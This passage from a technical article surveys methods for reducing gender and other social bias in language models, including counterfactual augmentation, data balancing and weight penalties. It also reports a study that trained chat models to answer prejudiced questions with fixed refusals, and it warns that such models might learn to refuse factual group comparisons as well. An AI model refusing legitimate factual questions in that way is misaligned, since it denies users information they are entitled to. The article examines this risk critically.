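| Neutral words, 10 passages | 60.3 | 84.0 | 55.5 |
| Neutral words, 100 passages | 60.8 | 83.6 | 56.5 |

The neutral words did not bring the StereoSet stereotype score closer to the ideal of 50. The phrases reduced stereotype scores modestly, and the 2.7-point drop on CrowS-Pairs with ten passages amounts to about seven of its 262 gender items. The loss in language modelling ability is uncertain, because an appendix reports different results for what seems to be the same test. There, the language modelling score is 84.6 with ten passages and 83.4 with a hundred, so the loss nearly disappears, but the stereotype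 score with a hundred passages is 59.4 instead of 58.0.

The appendix also reports that the stereotype score was 60.6 with ten randomly chosen passages and 59.3 with the ten most biased. With a hundred passages, the two selection methods gave almost the same score. Choosing the most biased passages may therefore help when there are very few, but the ten-passage scores had a standard deviation of about 0.7 over three runs, so the difference could be partly chance.

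Replacement needs only a word list, but it is crude. Thakur and colleagues give the example of "She needs a gynaecologist" becoming "Either he or she needs a gynaecologist". They advise against using it on an entire dataset, and did not test whether the resulting models treated people more fairly on any real task. Replacement also removes information. If every comment about women becomes a comment about a "person", the model cannot learn that a harmless sentence about women is harmless.

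### Counterfactual data augmentation

CDA adds a copy of each comment with the group terms swapped and the label unchanged. In the invented dataset, each "woman" comment gets a "man" copy, and vice versa. This gives 600 comments, 300 about each group, with 100 hostile comments in each group. This removes both skews without any weights, because every comment about one group now has a matching comment about the other.

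This is two-sided CDA, which keeps the original sentences. One-sided CDA trains only on the swapped copies. In the example, it would leave 100 "woman" comments, 20 of them hostile, and 200 "man" comments, 80 of them hostile. Both skews would be as large as before but reversed. That could be useful against a strong pre-trained bias, though it can over-correct. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) describes another variant, which swaps the terms in each text with a certain probability and makes no copies. With a probability of one half, the example would yield about 150 comments per group, 50 of them hostile, and the dataset would stay the same size.

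Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) needs a list of word pairs but no group or task labels, so it is convenient for unlabelled text. Gendered pairs such as "he" and "she" are easy to write. For religions or nationalities, the developer has to decide which group replaces which, and other words may also need to change, such as "mosque" in a sentence about Muslims.

Swapping can produce falsehoods, such as a man giving birth, and mismatches, such as a woman's name followed by "he". The label copied from the original sentence may also be wrong, because raters who found "women belong in the kitchen" hostile might not find "men belong in the kitchen" hostile. English pronouns are also hard to swap, because "his" should become "her" in "his book" but "hers" in "the book was his". In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) used a parser, a program that identifies each word's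 grammatical role, to tell these two uses apart.

The grammar is much harder in languages where other words agree with the gender of a noun. In Spanish, making "el ingeniero experto" (the skilled engineer) feminine changes all three words, giving "la ingeniera experta". *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) presents a four-step method for such languages. The method analyses the grammar of the sentence, changes the gender of one noun, works out which other words must change with it, and generates their new forms. The third step uses a probabilistic model that scores how well the endings of grammatically linked words agree.

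Native speakers corrected 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences by hand for comparison. The method produced the right form for 90% of the words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, not counting the noun that the researchers had changed themselves. Those figures include words that needed no change. The method missed about a quarter of the Spanish words that needed a new gender. It handled phrases such as "ingeniero y escritor" (engineer and writer) poorly, because nothing in the grammar shows that both nouns refer to the same person.

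Zmigrod and colleagues also trained language models on the augmented text in Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian, and compared the probabilities of phrases such as "the good male engineer" and "the good female engineer". Gender stereotyping fell by a factor of 2.5 on average, with no loss of grammaticality. Unlike LPBS, their measure does not divide the probabilities by a prior, so some of the improvement may come from removing frequency skew.

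A study of larger models gives mixed support for CDA. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on anti-stereotypical sentences from StereoSet, which is close to one-sided CDA, as a baseline for their own method in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*. The overall StereoSet score of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, fell from 67.7 to 55.2, and that of Mistral-7B fell from 65.2 to 47.6, slightly past the neutral score of 50. On the religion items of CrowS-Pairs, however, Llama 3's score fell from 74.3 to 51.4 while Mistral's rose from 69.5 to 71.4. The improvement on StereoSet, which had supplied the training sentences, did not reliably carry over to CrowS-Pairs.

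### Swapping pronouns during pre-training

The clearest evidence that word counts cause bias comes from experiments that repeated part of a model's pre-training. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) released a family of models together with their training text, its exact order and many intermediate versions of each model. This let them rerun the last 7% of training with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones and everything else the same. They did this for four models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (weights), and also reran the last 21% for a model with 1.4 billion.

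Bias fell at every model size on CrowS-Pairs and on a version of WinoBias, a test in which the model chooses between "him" and "her" for a person with a given occupation. Scores on a general test of text prediction barely changed. The largest model overcorrected and more often chose the pronoun that contradicted the stereotype.

This experiment replaced one skew with another, since the altered text contained almost no masculine pronouns. A model that had come to favour "her" in every sentence would match the stereotype for female-stereotyped occupations and go against it for male-stereotyped ones, so its score would move towards neutral even if its associations between occupations and gender hadn't changed. A general preference for "her" can't easily explain why the largest model went past neutral. That may have happened because stereotypically male occupations had appeared with "he" so often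 that, after the replacement, they appeared with "she" more often than stereotypically female occupations did.

Nadkarni and colleagues tested a more selective form of pronoun swapping on the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, a fully open family of models. They picked WinoBias sentence pairs on which the model was right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and wrong when it didn't. They then swapped pronouns only in documents that mentioned the professions in those pairs, towards "she" for stereotypically male professions and towards "he" for stereotypically female ones. The accuracy gap shrank with both kinds of swap and at both sizes, which a general preference for one pronoun would not explain as easily.

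The researchers compared each altered run with a rerun on the original text, and repeated every run three times. The repetition was necessary because even runs with the same starting point and the same data in the same order gave different results, which they attribute to how training is divided among processors. Both experiments altered pre-training at a scale that most developers who fine-tune models can't match, but they show that editing the words around mentions of a group can change what a model has already learned about it.

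### Rewriting the swapped sentences with a larger model

Fine-tuning on sentences whose gendered words have been swapped can make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Parihar and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the swapped sentences and the model's pre-training text. Their method, Context-CDA, swaps the gendered words in news commentaries and then uses a larger model, Llama 3 8B, to rewrite each sentence with more context.

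The researchers then filter out sentences that are ambiguous for the smaller model, which is the one being corrected. They sample several rewordings of each sentence, group those with the same meaning, and measure how widely the smaller model's probability is spread across the meanings. They discard the 30% of sentences with the widest spread and fine-tune on the rest.

| Model and fine-tuning data | StereoSet stereotype score | StereoSet language modelling score | CrowS-Pairs score |
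|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | 59.95 | 79.87 | 58.01 |
| BERT, plain CDA | 58.55 | 68.41 | 54.96 |
| BERT, Context-CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 53.43 |
| GPT-2, none | 63.17 | 77.46 | 51.52 |
| GPT-2, plain CDA | 57.34 | 69.61 | 50.01 |
| GPT-2, Context-CDA | 56.13 | 75.25 | 50.76 |

The main gain from Context-CDA is in language modelling. It lowered BERT's language modelling score by only about one point, compared with more than 11 for plain CDA. The further reductions in stereotype score are about a point and could easily be noise. When Parihar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 to predict occupations from biographies, the gap between men and women was about the same after Context-CDA as after plain CDA. They report similar patterns on StereoSet for three more models, including one with a billion parameters.

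These results don't show how much the swapping contributed, because the main comparison has no model fine-tuned on rewritten sentences without swaps. Rewriting also requires a larger model to process every sentence, and any stereotypes in the context that model generates end up in the training data. A developer would need to repeat the word counts after the rewriting.

### Fine-tuning chat models on disguised questions

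Chat models need a different kind of example, since much of the concern is about how they answer leading questions. In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations*, Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025) started with 385 questions that invite a prejudiced answer, such as which of two groups is lazier. They disguised each question in six ways, for example by swapping the order of the groups, reversing the attribute, or calling the question hypothetical. The disguised questions often drew biased answers. Placing a related sentence in front of the questions, for instance, cut Llama 3.1 8B's share of unbiased answers from 61.3% to 33.8%.

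The original and disguised questions made up 2,695 training examples, each paired with a fixed reply such as "I can't answer that." To stop the models from refusing everything, the researchers added the same number of ordinary factual questions with correct answers. They tested three small open models on a separate set of 385 questions and their disguised versions. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and its judgements matched a human check in 96.7% of 420 cases.

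| Model | Unbiased answers before | Unbiased answers after | Ordinary questions correct before | Ordinary questions correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.7% | 88.9% | 54.3% | 53.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76.0% | 88.8% | 53.2% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 54.9% | 87.6% | 45.8% | 44.4% |

None of the small drops on ordinary questions was statistically significant. Fine-tuning also worked more reliably than putting seven example answers in the prompt, which raised the share of unbiased answers only for the DeepSeek model and lowered it for both Llama models. The improvement from fine-tuning varied by topic. Llama 3.1's share of unbiased answers rose from 15.6% to 61.0% on questions about age, and reached 99.7% on questions about religion.

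The test questions used the same templates and disguises as the training questions, so the results provide little evidence about prejudice in other forms, such as a story or a job reference. The method also doesn't balance the data in the sense used for the invented dataset, because almost every comparison between social groups in training came with a refusal or a denial. This is itself a strong association skew, and a model could learn from it to refuse any question that compares two groups, including a factual one about life expectancy or pay. The study's ordinary questions avoided such comparisons, so they could not show whether this had happened.

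## Why bias can survive balanced data

Even if a developer makes group and label statistically independent in the training data, the fine-tuned model can still treat the groups differently. Researchers have traced this to words that signal a group without naming it, associations from pre-training, a second attribute correlated with the label, and words whose use depends on group and label together. These causes need different fixes, so a developer benefits from finding out which one is present.

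### Words that signal a group without naming it

Steed and colleagues tested balancing on more than 400,000 online biographies from 28 occupations. They used a version of the dataset without pronouns, so RoBERTa could infer gender only from proxy words such as "mother". They used the original pronouns only to sort the biographies into a "he" group and a "she" group. Within each occupation, they randomly deleted biographies from the larger group until the two were the same size. Half of the nurses and half of the surgeons were then in the "she" group, so group and occupation were independent, which is the aim of joint balancing.

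Balancing the data had almost no effect on the bias. Across the 28 occupations, the bias after balancing had a correlation of 0.94 with the bias before it. The published chart also shows that the gaps barely shrank, which the correlation alone can't establish, because halving every gap would give a correlation of 1. Baksi and colleagues repeated the experiment on BERT and got the same result.

Steed and colleagues point out that resampling leaves the sentences themselves unchanged, but this can't fully explain why bias survives. Bias can survive when the frequency of a word like "mother" in women's biographies also varies with occupation. If the word appeared in 20% of women's biographies in every occupation, balancing would make it useless for predicting occupation, because it would occur equally often among nurses and surgeons.

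Suppose a balanced dataset has biographies of 100 women and 100 men in each of two occupations, nursing and surgery. The word "mother" appears in the biographies of 30 female nurses, 10 female surgeons and no men, so 30 of the 40 biographies containing it belong to nurses. A classifier can lower its loss by treating "mother" as evidence of nursing, which makes it more likely to misclassify the 10 surgeons whose biographies mention it.

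Baksi and colleagues then removed the proxy words themselves. They took BERT's internal vector for each word in the biographies, looked for frequent words whose vectors were similar to those of "he" or "she", and checked by hand that these words were gendered. They deleted the top 75 from the biographies and fine-tuned BERT again. This reduced the bias for every occupation. They show the reduction in a chart without giving its size, and don't report the effect on accuracy. Accuracy could well fall, because a gendered word such as "actress" can also be good evidence of someone's occupation.

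In the abstract of the same paper, however, Baksi and colleagues write that "even slight changes to co-occurrence rates" in the fine-tuning data significantly affect the bias of a pre-trained model. Equalising the pronouns within each occupation changes co-occurrence rates a lot, yet it had no effect. Steed and colleagues state the opposite in their abstract, that simple changes of this kind are ineffective after pre-training, which fits the resampling results of both studies. Baksi and colleagues may have been thinking of the 75 deleted words, but deleting them was not a slight change either.

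To look for proxies, a developer can remove the group terms and train a simple classifier to guess the group from the remaining text. Similarly, Baksi and colleagues used an older set of word vectors to give each word a "femaleness score", based on where it fell on a line from male to female words, and averaged the scores over each biography. Guessing "female" whenever the average was above zero was correct 96% of the time. If the pronouns had already been removed at that stage, as in the rest of the study, the other words were enough to predict gender this accurately.

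A high score on such a test shows that proxies exist, but not that they cause harm. The developer also needs to count how often each proxy appears with each combination of group and label, as in the "mother" example.

First names are proxies too, and a list of pronouns and family words would miss them. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) describes a test in which Llama-3.1-8B predicted people's occupations from short descriptions, with different names in the prompt. It correctly identified pastors more often and dietitians less often when the name sounded masculine. The model wasn't fine-tuned for the task, so the result doesn't show whether balancing the data would have helped.

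### Associations that pre-training supplies

In another experiment, Steed and colleagues deleted mentions of 50 group terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim", from the Wikipedia comments and fine-tuned RoBERTa on what remained to detect toxicity. They did the same with a copy of RoBERTa that had random starting weights and so had learned nothing from pre-training. They compared each classifier's pattern of bias across the 50 terms with that of the ordinary pre-trained model fine-tuned on all the comments.

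| Correlation with the ordinary model's bias | All comments kept | All mentions of group terms deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 1 (the reference) | 0.93 |
| Not pre-trained | 0.64 | 0.09 |

Pre-training and the comments could each produce much of the same bias without the other. Without pre-training, the classifier learned the bias from the comments, and when the comments contained no mentions, the bias was already in the pre-trained model. It disappeared only when both sources were missing, so removing one can achieve very little even if it is a cause. Baksi and colleagues found the same with BERT.

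The correlation of 0.09 is weaker evidence than it looks. Even with all the comments, the classifier without pre-training was correct only 67.4% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the pre-trained one. If about a tenth of the test comments were toxic, as in the sample that Dixon and colleagues used, a classifier that labelled every comment harmless would have been correct about 90% of the time. A model this poor makes many errors unrelated to group terms, which would also lower the correlation. The printed formula for the bias has the same error as the one in Baksi's paper.

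Steed and colleagues also report that, for pre-trained models fine-tuned on the reduced data, a 10% decrease in mentions of a term corresponded to a 7.2% decrease in false positives. Their regression compares different terms within the same model, so it doesn't show that deleting mentions of a particular term would help, and it need not contradict their main result.

A developer can check for pre-trained bias by giving the fine-tuned classifier a group term with no other text, as Baksi and colleagues did with "gay". If the classifier flags a term that never occurred in a toxic fine-tuning comment, the association probably came from pre-training. With a model as small as RoBERTa, the developer can also fine-tune a copy that starts from random weights and compare the two, as long as the copy is accurate enough for a fair comparison.

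### Whether removing bias before fine-tuning helps

Bias can persist after fine-tuning even when it has been reduced in the pre-trained model. Steed and colleagues used SentDebias, which finds the directions in a model's word vectors that distinguish the groups and subtracts them. This reduced the bias they measured with templates before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the biographies, however, surgeons with "he" biographies were still 1.3 times as likely as those with "she" biographies to be classified correctly. Even when they applied the method at 50 times its normal strength, the pattern of bias across occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with the original.

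Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) had more success with a different method in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset while penalising it for relying on group terms. They then replaced the layer that produced the final classification and fine-tuned the whole model on other data with no penalty. Two of their datasets consisted of posts that people had labelled as hateful or not, taken from the social network Gab and from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

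The table gives Dixon and colleagues' measure of bias, which is the sum of the group terms' differences in false positive rate on 77,000 artificial sentences.

| Training | Gab, after training on other Gab posts | Gab, after Stormfront | Stormfront, after Gab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final dataset only | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Earlier dataset without the penalty, then final | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Earlier dataset with the penalty, then final | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
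| Final dataset only, with the penalty | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

When both datasets came from Gab, the benefit of the penalty clearly lasted through the second round of fine-tuning. The evidence is weaker when the datasets differed. In the move from Stormfront to Gab, extra training without the penalty accounted for most of the reduction in bias, and the further drop with the penalty, from 14.0 to 12.2, is smaller than the reported variation between runs (3.3). Applying the penalty during the final fine-tuning reduced bias much more, but it also lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification performance, from 49.6 to 43.4 on the full Gab dataset. The model penalised earlier scored 49.9.

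Jin and colleagues also reported a failure, when they fine-tuned a model to predict occupations and then to work out whom a pronoun referred to. The F1 gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 8.0 points with no earlier training, 10.5 with ordinary earlier training, and 9.3 with earlier training designed to remove gender information. The debiasing reduced the gap, but not enough to offset the harm from the extra training. On African American English, by contrast, debiasing the earlier model worked better than debiasing the final one. The share of tweets in that dialect that the classifier correctly left unflagged rose from 78.8% to 81.2% when the earlier model was debiased, and fell to 77.5% when the final model was debiased instead.

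The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Both used RoBERTa, but Steed's team edited its word vectors, whereas Jin and colleagues trained the whole model to make a decision without relying on group terms, and had the most success when the model's next task was very similar. Jin's team also measured the size of the error gaps, while much of the evidence from Steed's team consists of correlations, which would miss an equal reduction in every gap. Steed and colleagues consider the earlier results broadly compatible with their own, because both show that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned before. A developer can reasonably expect some benefit from debiasing a model on a closely related task, but should still test it on the final task.

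### Pre-trained bias in larger generative models

The toxicity and biography experiments used models with roughly 110 to 125 million parameters. Larger models can show the same kind of bias before a developer fine-tunes them. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 identified occupations from biographies correctly for 76.4% of women and 69.2% of men. The overall gap in true positive rates was only 6.1 points because much larger gaps within individual occupations partly cancelled out. The root-mean-square gap across occupations was 28.5 points, although small numbers of biographies in some occupations may have inflated it.

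*Bias after Prompting* examined four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers measured how much a pronoun changed the model's choice of whom a sentence referred to, first using the model's raw word probabilities and then using ordinary prompts. The two sets of results had correlations of at least 0.94, and of at least 0.90 when the researchers balanced the worked examples in the prompt.

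This is less surprising than it sounds, because prompting leaves the weights unchanged and the comparison is between two ways of questioning the same model. The size of the bias could also change a good deal. With a simple prompt, the average gap for Llama 3 70B fell from 22.0 to 9.9 points, although the bias largely kept its pattern across occupations.

Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, is a better test because it changes the model's weights. Here too, *Bias after Prompting* reports correlations above 0.98 between the biases of Mistral and Falcon before and after tuning, though the biases became somewhat smaller. Liu and colleagues found that weight changes designed to debias the original Llama and Mistral models also worked on the instruction-tuned versions. They conclude that bias is so firmly established in pre-training that ordinary fine-tuning can't alter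 it. That may be true of fine-tuning that isn't aimed at bias, but Jin and colleagues reduced bias in RoBERTa by fine-tuning it with a penalty for relying on group terms.

Debiasing these models before they are put to use may be more worthwhile than the RoBERTa results suggest. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* reports that reducing gender stereotypes inside Gemma and Phi, two families of open models, often coincided with fairer decisions on later tasks. The improvements were largest when the researchers also addressed bias on the task itself. But larger reductions in stereotypes inside the model did not reliably bring larger improvements in its decisions.

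In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) made the most detailed comparison of fine-tuning data with a generative model's behaviour. They studied the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, whose developers published its data and intermediate versions. They had each version write short stories about a person with a given occupation and level of education, and recorded which gender it chose. Compared with the original model, the odds of a female character were 2.3 times as high after supervised fine-tuning and 3.1 times as high after two further stages, which trained the model on preferences between answers and on tasks with checkable results.

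The fine-tuning data contained only 7.7% more female than male words, which Gadhia and colleagues consider too small a difference to explain the model's shift towards women. For most of the 15 occupations they studied, the data mentioned men more often than women. A developer who relied on those counts might have added more mentions of women and pushed the model even further towards women. The original model's occupational stereotypes also persisted despite the general shift.

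Part of the first increase may be due to the wording of the prompts, because the original model can't follow instructions and needed a differently worded prompt. That doesn't explain the later increases, since all the tuned versions received the same prompt. However, the researchers didn't rebalance the data and retrain the model, and none of the sources found for this topic report doing so on a generative model of this size while testing for each of these failures separately.

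### When joint balancing is guaranteed to work

Schrouff and colleagues worked out conditions under which joint balancing is certain to succeed. They divide the content of an example into features connected with the label but not the group, features connected with the group but not the label, and features connected with both. Call the ones connected only with the label "task features". Two things must then be true of the original data:

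- Among examples with the same label, the task features give no information about the group.
- Among examples from the same group, all the other features give no information about the label or the task features.

If both conditions hold, the best possible model trained on the balanced data relies only on the task features. Its average loss stays the same however strongly group and label are correlated in new data, provided nothing else about the data changes. No other model does better across that whole range. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so balancing may work without them. The result also assumes an ideal model, and a real one may fail to separate the task features from the rest.

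The biographies could easily break both conditions. If female surgeons tend to work in different specialties from male surgeons, a description of a surgeon's work gives information about the surgeon's gender. In the invented example, the word "mother" gives information about occupation among women.

Schrouff and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, where they could control every correlation. A small network classified each digit as below five or not, and red or blue noise at the top of the image represented the group. In the unbalanced data, 95% of the low digits had red noise, compared with 10% of the high digits. They then tested each network on images without this misleading correlation.

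| Training data | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy without the correlation | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Jointly balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Jointly balanced, with a second factor | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Jointly balanced, with entangled signals | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

Joint balancing worked very well when nothing else interfered. Before balancing, the researchers could recover the colour of the noise almost perfectly from the network's internal representation, but afterwards they did no better than chance.

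### A second correlated factor

In the experiment in the third row of the table, Schrouff and colleagues added a green cross to the left or right of each image. The cross's position was correlated with the digit and with the colour of the noise, but they balanced only the digits and the colours. The network then relied on the cross, and its accuracy fell when the cross no longer predicted the digit.

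Balancing still removed most of the difference in error rates between the colours. On a measure of that difference, where zero means equal treatment, the network scored 0.09, compared with 0.54 for the unbalanced network and 0.02 for the successfully balanced one. The larger problem was that the network still used a shortcut and did badly on images where the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

In text, the second factor could be the length of a comment, the website it came from, or another social group. Dixon and colleagues balanced their toxicity data separately within each range of comment lengths to avoid this problem.

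Balancing one attribute can also skew another, as Schrouff and colleagues show for cases where a developer balances only the labels. Suppose a quarter of comments are toxic, and that all the toxic comments and a third of the harmless ones mention a particular religion. Half of all comments then mention the religion. If the developer gives toxic and harmless comments equal total weight, the comments that mention the religion make up two thirds of the weighted data.

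A developer can look for a second factor by calculating the correlation between the label and every other recorded attribute, before and after balancing. Schrouff and colleagues did this for photographs of celebrities, in which about half of the women but only 7% of the men had blond hair. Balancing hair colour and gender raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, still well below the overall accuracy of 83.9%. None of the 39 other attributes stood out as the cause. After further tests, the researchers suspected either several small correlations acting together or an unrecorded attribute. This check can't rule out a second factor, because it covers only the attributes in the dataset.

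### Signals that depend on both group and label

An entangled signal is a feature that depends on both group and label. Suppose a dataset has 100 hostile and 100 harmless comments about women, and the same numbers about men, so that group and label are exactly independent. Suppose also that a certain word appears in every comment except the harmless ones about men.

The word appears in 300 comments, of which 200 are hostile. A classifier that used only this word would estimate a two-thirds probability of hostility when the word is present and zero when it is absent. If it flagged every comment with an estimate above one half, it would flag every harmless comment about a woman and no harmless comment about a man. Reweighting can't help, because the data are already balanced.

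Schrouff and colleagues built the same structure into the digit images for the last row of the table. In training, the noise was red if the digit was low and the image belonged to the first group, and blue otherwise. In the test images, the colour depended only on the group. The worst-group accuracy of zero is probably due to high digits with red noise, because red noise had appeared only with low digits in training.

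This test is harsher than most real cases because the meaning of the colour changed between training and testing. Still, the 90.3% accuracy on data similar to the training set did not reveal the failure. A developer therefore needs to measure accuracy separately for each combination of group and label, preferably on text from a different source.

Developers can also find entangled signals by counting words. A word is suspect if its frequency differs both between labels within one group and between groups within one label. In the biography example, "mother" meets both criteria because it appears more often in the biographies of female nurses than in those of female surgeons or male nurses. Some proxy words are therefore entangled signals. Reweighting whole examples isn't enough for these words, so the developer has to edit or add text, or constrain the training.

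### When balancing creates a new association

Joint balancing also had limited success in the BERT experiment on Amazon reviews, where it raised worst-group accuracy but the model was still not very accurate. Schrouff and colleagues attribute this to the direction of cause and effect. Readers decided whether a review was helpful after reading it, so the text influenced the label, whereas in the digit experiment the label determined what the image looked like.

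Suppose, for example, that groups A and B each write 100 good reviews and 100 bad ones. Readers favour group A, so they mark 90 of its good reviews and 40 of its bad ones as helpful, compared with 60 and 10 for group B. Joint balancing gives more weight to the group A reviews not marked helpful, which are mostly bad, and to the group B reviews marked helpful, which are mostly good. After weighting, good reviews make up about 42% of group A's total and 58% of group B's, although both groups wrote equally well.

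Balancing has removed the association between group and label but created one between group and quality. Toxicity labels may have the same problem, because raters also read a comment before judging it. A developer can check by comparing the groups before and after balancing on features that balancing should not have changed, such as length, spelling or the share of comments containing a swear word.

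## What dropout and L2 penalties do to a learned association

A developer can still try to stop a model from learning a biased association that remains in the fine-tuning data. Dropout and L2 penalties are the easiest constraints to try because both are standard settings in training software. They weaken many associations at once, so their value against social bias depends on whether they weaken stereotypes more than the associations the model needs.

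### The L2 penalty

Let $L(w)$ be the ordinary training loss of a model with weights $w$. With an L2 penalty, the loss becomes

$$\tilde{L}(w) = L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

The developer chooses $\lambda$, the strength of the penalty. Gradient descent, the basic training method, then moves the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers this total fastest. With a learning rate of $\eta$, one step is

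$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(\nabla L(w) + \lambda w) = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\nabla L(w).$$

With an L2 penalty, each training step shrinks every weight by the same percentage and also adjusts it to fit the data better. A weight can stay large only if these adjustments keep offsetting the shrinkage.

### An example with one weight

Lee and Chung's Korean comments contained 281 terms for women and 134 for men, so terms for women made up 0.677 of the total. Suppose a model must predict whether "woman" or "man" fills a blank, and has a single weight $\theta$, the log-odds of "woman". It gives "woman" a probability of $\sigma(\theta) = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$. The penalised loss is lowest where

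$$\sigma(\theta) - 0.677 + \lambda\theta = 0.$$

Without a penalty, $\theta$ is 0.74 and the model reproduces the skew exactly. The penalty pulls $\theta$ towards zero, where the two words are equally likely. The table also includes a useful association for comparison. In the data, "they" is followed by "are" rather than "is" 99% of the time.

| $\lambda$ | Probability of "woman" | Probability of "are" after "they" |
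|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.677 | 0.990 |
| 0.01 | 0.670 | 0.959 |
| 0.1 | 0.626 | 0.831 |
| 1 | 0.535 | 0.597 |

An L2 penalty of 1 removes four fifths of the skew, but the model then predicts "is" after "they" 40% of the time. The penalty depends only on the size of a weight, so it weakens rules of grammar as well as stereotypes.

In this example, every training case involves the association. If only a fraction $f$ of cases do, and $q$ is the share in the data, the equation becomes $f(\sigma(\theta) - q) + \lambda\theta = 0$, which is equivalent to raising the penalty to $\lambda/f$. With $q$ at 75% and $\lambda$ at 0.01, the predicted share is 74% if every case involves the association, but only 55% if one in a hundred does. An L2 penalty therefore shrinks rare associations most, which is useful if the association is a coincidence in a handful of comments, but harmful if it is accurate information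 about a group that people seldom mention.

A bias score can also improve because a model is losing knowledge in general. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment*, fine-tuned BERT on news text that contained no gendered words. The model's StereoSet score for gender reached the ideal of 50 and then tended to go past it, towards reversed stereotypes. The model also became worse at predicting text and at a sentiment task. Forgetting caused these changes, not a penalty, but they show why a score of 50 after heavy regularisation needs checking against performance.

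### Weight decay in AdamW

Developers usually train language models with a variant of Adam, a method that divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size. If the loss includes an L2 penalty, Adam divides the penalty's gradient as well. AdamW, a later version, shrinks the weights in a separate step. Leaving out minor terms, the two updates are

$$\text{Adam with L2:}\quad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m + \lambda\theta}{\sqrt{v}}, \qquad \text{AdamW:}\quad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}} - \eta\lambda\theta,$$

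where $m$ is a running average of the gradient and $v$ a running average of its square.

Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that an L2 penalty and weight decay are equivalent for plain gradient descent once $\lambda$ is rescaled by the learning rate. They are not equivalent for Adam. With an L2 penalty, Adam shrinks weights with large gradients relatively little, whereas AdamW, which uses weight decay, shrinks all weights at the same rate. Loshchilov and Hutter also found that common software libraries used the name "weight decay" for the L2 penalty. A study of bias that reports using either one should therefore also name the optimizer.

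The values of $\lambda$ in the table don't carry over to AdamW, which balances the two forces differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical setting for large language models. With a learning rate of 0.00002, that setting shrinks each weight by 0.0002% per step, or about 0.2% over 1,000 steps. Ordinary weight decay can therefore hardly weaken an association from pre-training during a short fine-tuning run.

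### A pull towards zero or towards the pre-trained model

Zero is an odd target for a model that has already learned a great deal. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, proposed penalising the distance from the pre-trained weights $w^0$ instead:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w - w^0\|^2.$$

In experiments with fine-tuned image classifiers, penalties that pull weights toward their pre-trained values gave better results than the standard L2 penalty, which pulls them toward zero. This difference matters a lot for social bias. Suppose the one-weight model gave "woman" a probability of 0.40 before fine-tuning. With the pre-trained weight as the target and a $\lambda$ of 1, the probability ends at 0.454, between the old prediction and the 0.677 in the data. A stronger penalty moves it closer to 0.40, not to one half. The method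 limits the bias that a model picks up from fine-tuning data, but it also preserves pre-trained bias.

Liu, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on gender-swapped text while penalising any departure from the original model's predictions. Such a penalty could also block a deliberate correction, but BERT still reached a satisfactory StereoSet score at all three penalty strengths they tried. The penalty was meant to reduce the model's general forgetting, but it did not.

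Many developers now fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each pre-trained weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to it. If $A$ and $B$ shrink to zero, $W + BA$ becomes $W$ again. Ordinary weight decay therefore pulls a LoRA model back towards the pre-trained model, including its social biases. In full fine-tuning, the same weight-decay setting pulls the weights towards zero instead.

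### How a real network differs from the example

Each weight in a network contributes to many predictions, so shrinking one may weaken several learned associations at once, such as a stereotype, a fact and a spelling rule.

A network also multiplies weights across layers, which changes the penalty's effect. Suppose $\theta$ is the product of two weights, $a$ and $b$, each with an L2 penalty. For a given $\theta$, the penalty is smallest when $a$ and $b$ are equal in size, and it then equals $\lambda|\theta|$ instead of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\theta^2$. The predicted share of "woman" is now $0.677 - \lambda$ until $\lambda$ reaches 0.177, where the share settles at one half and the skew disappears. At that $\lambda$, "are" after "they" still has a probability of 0.813. So a network may drop weak associations and retain strong ones. This is more encouraging than the table, but the penalty would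 still preserve a stereotype with strong support in the data and remove a useful association as weak as the skew.

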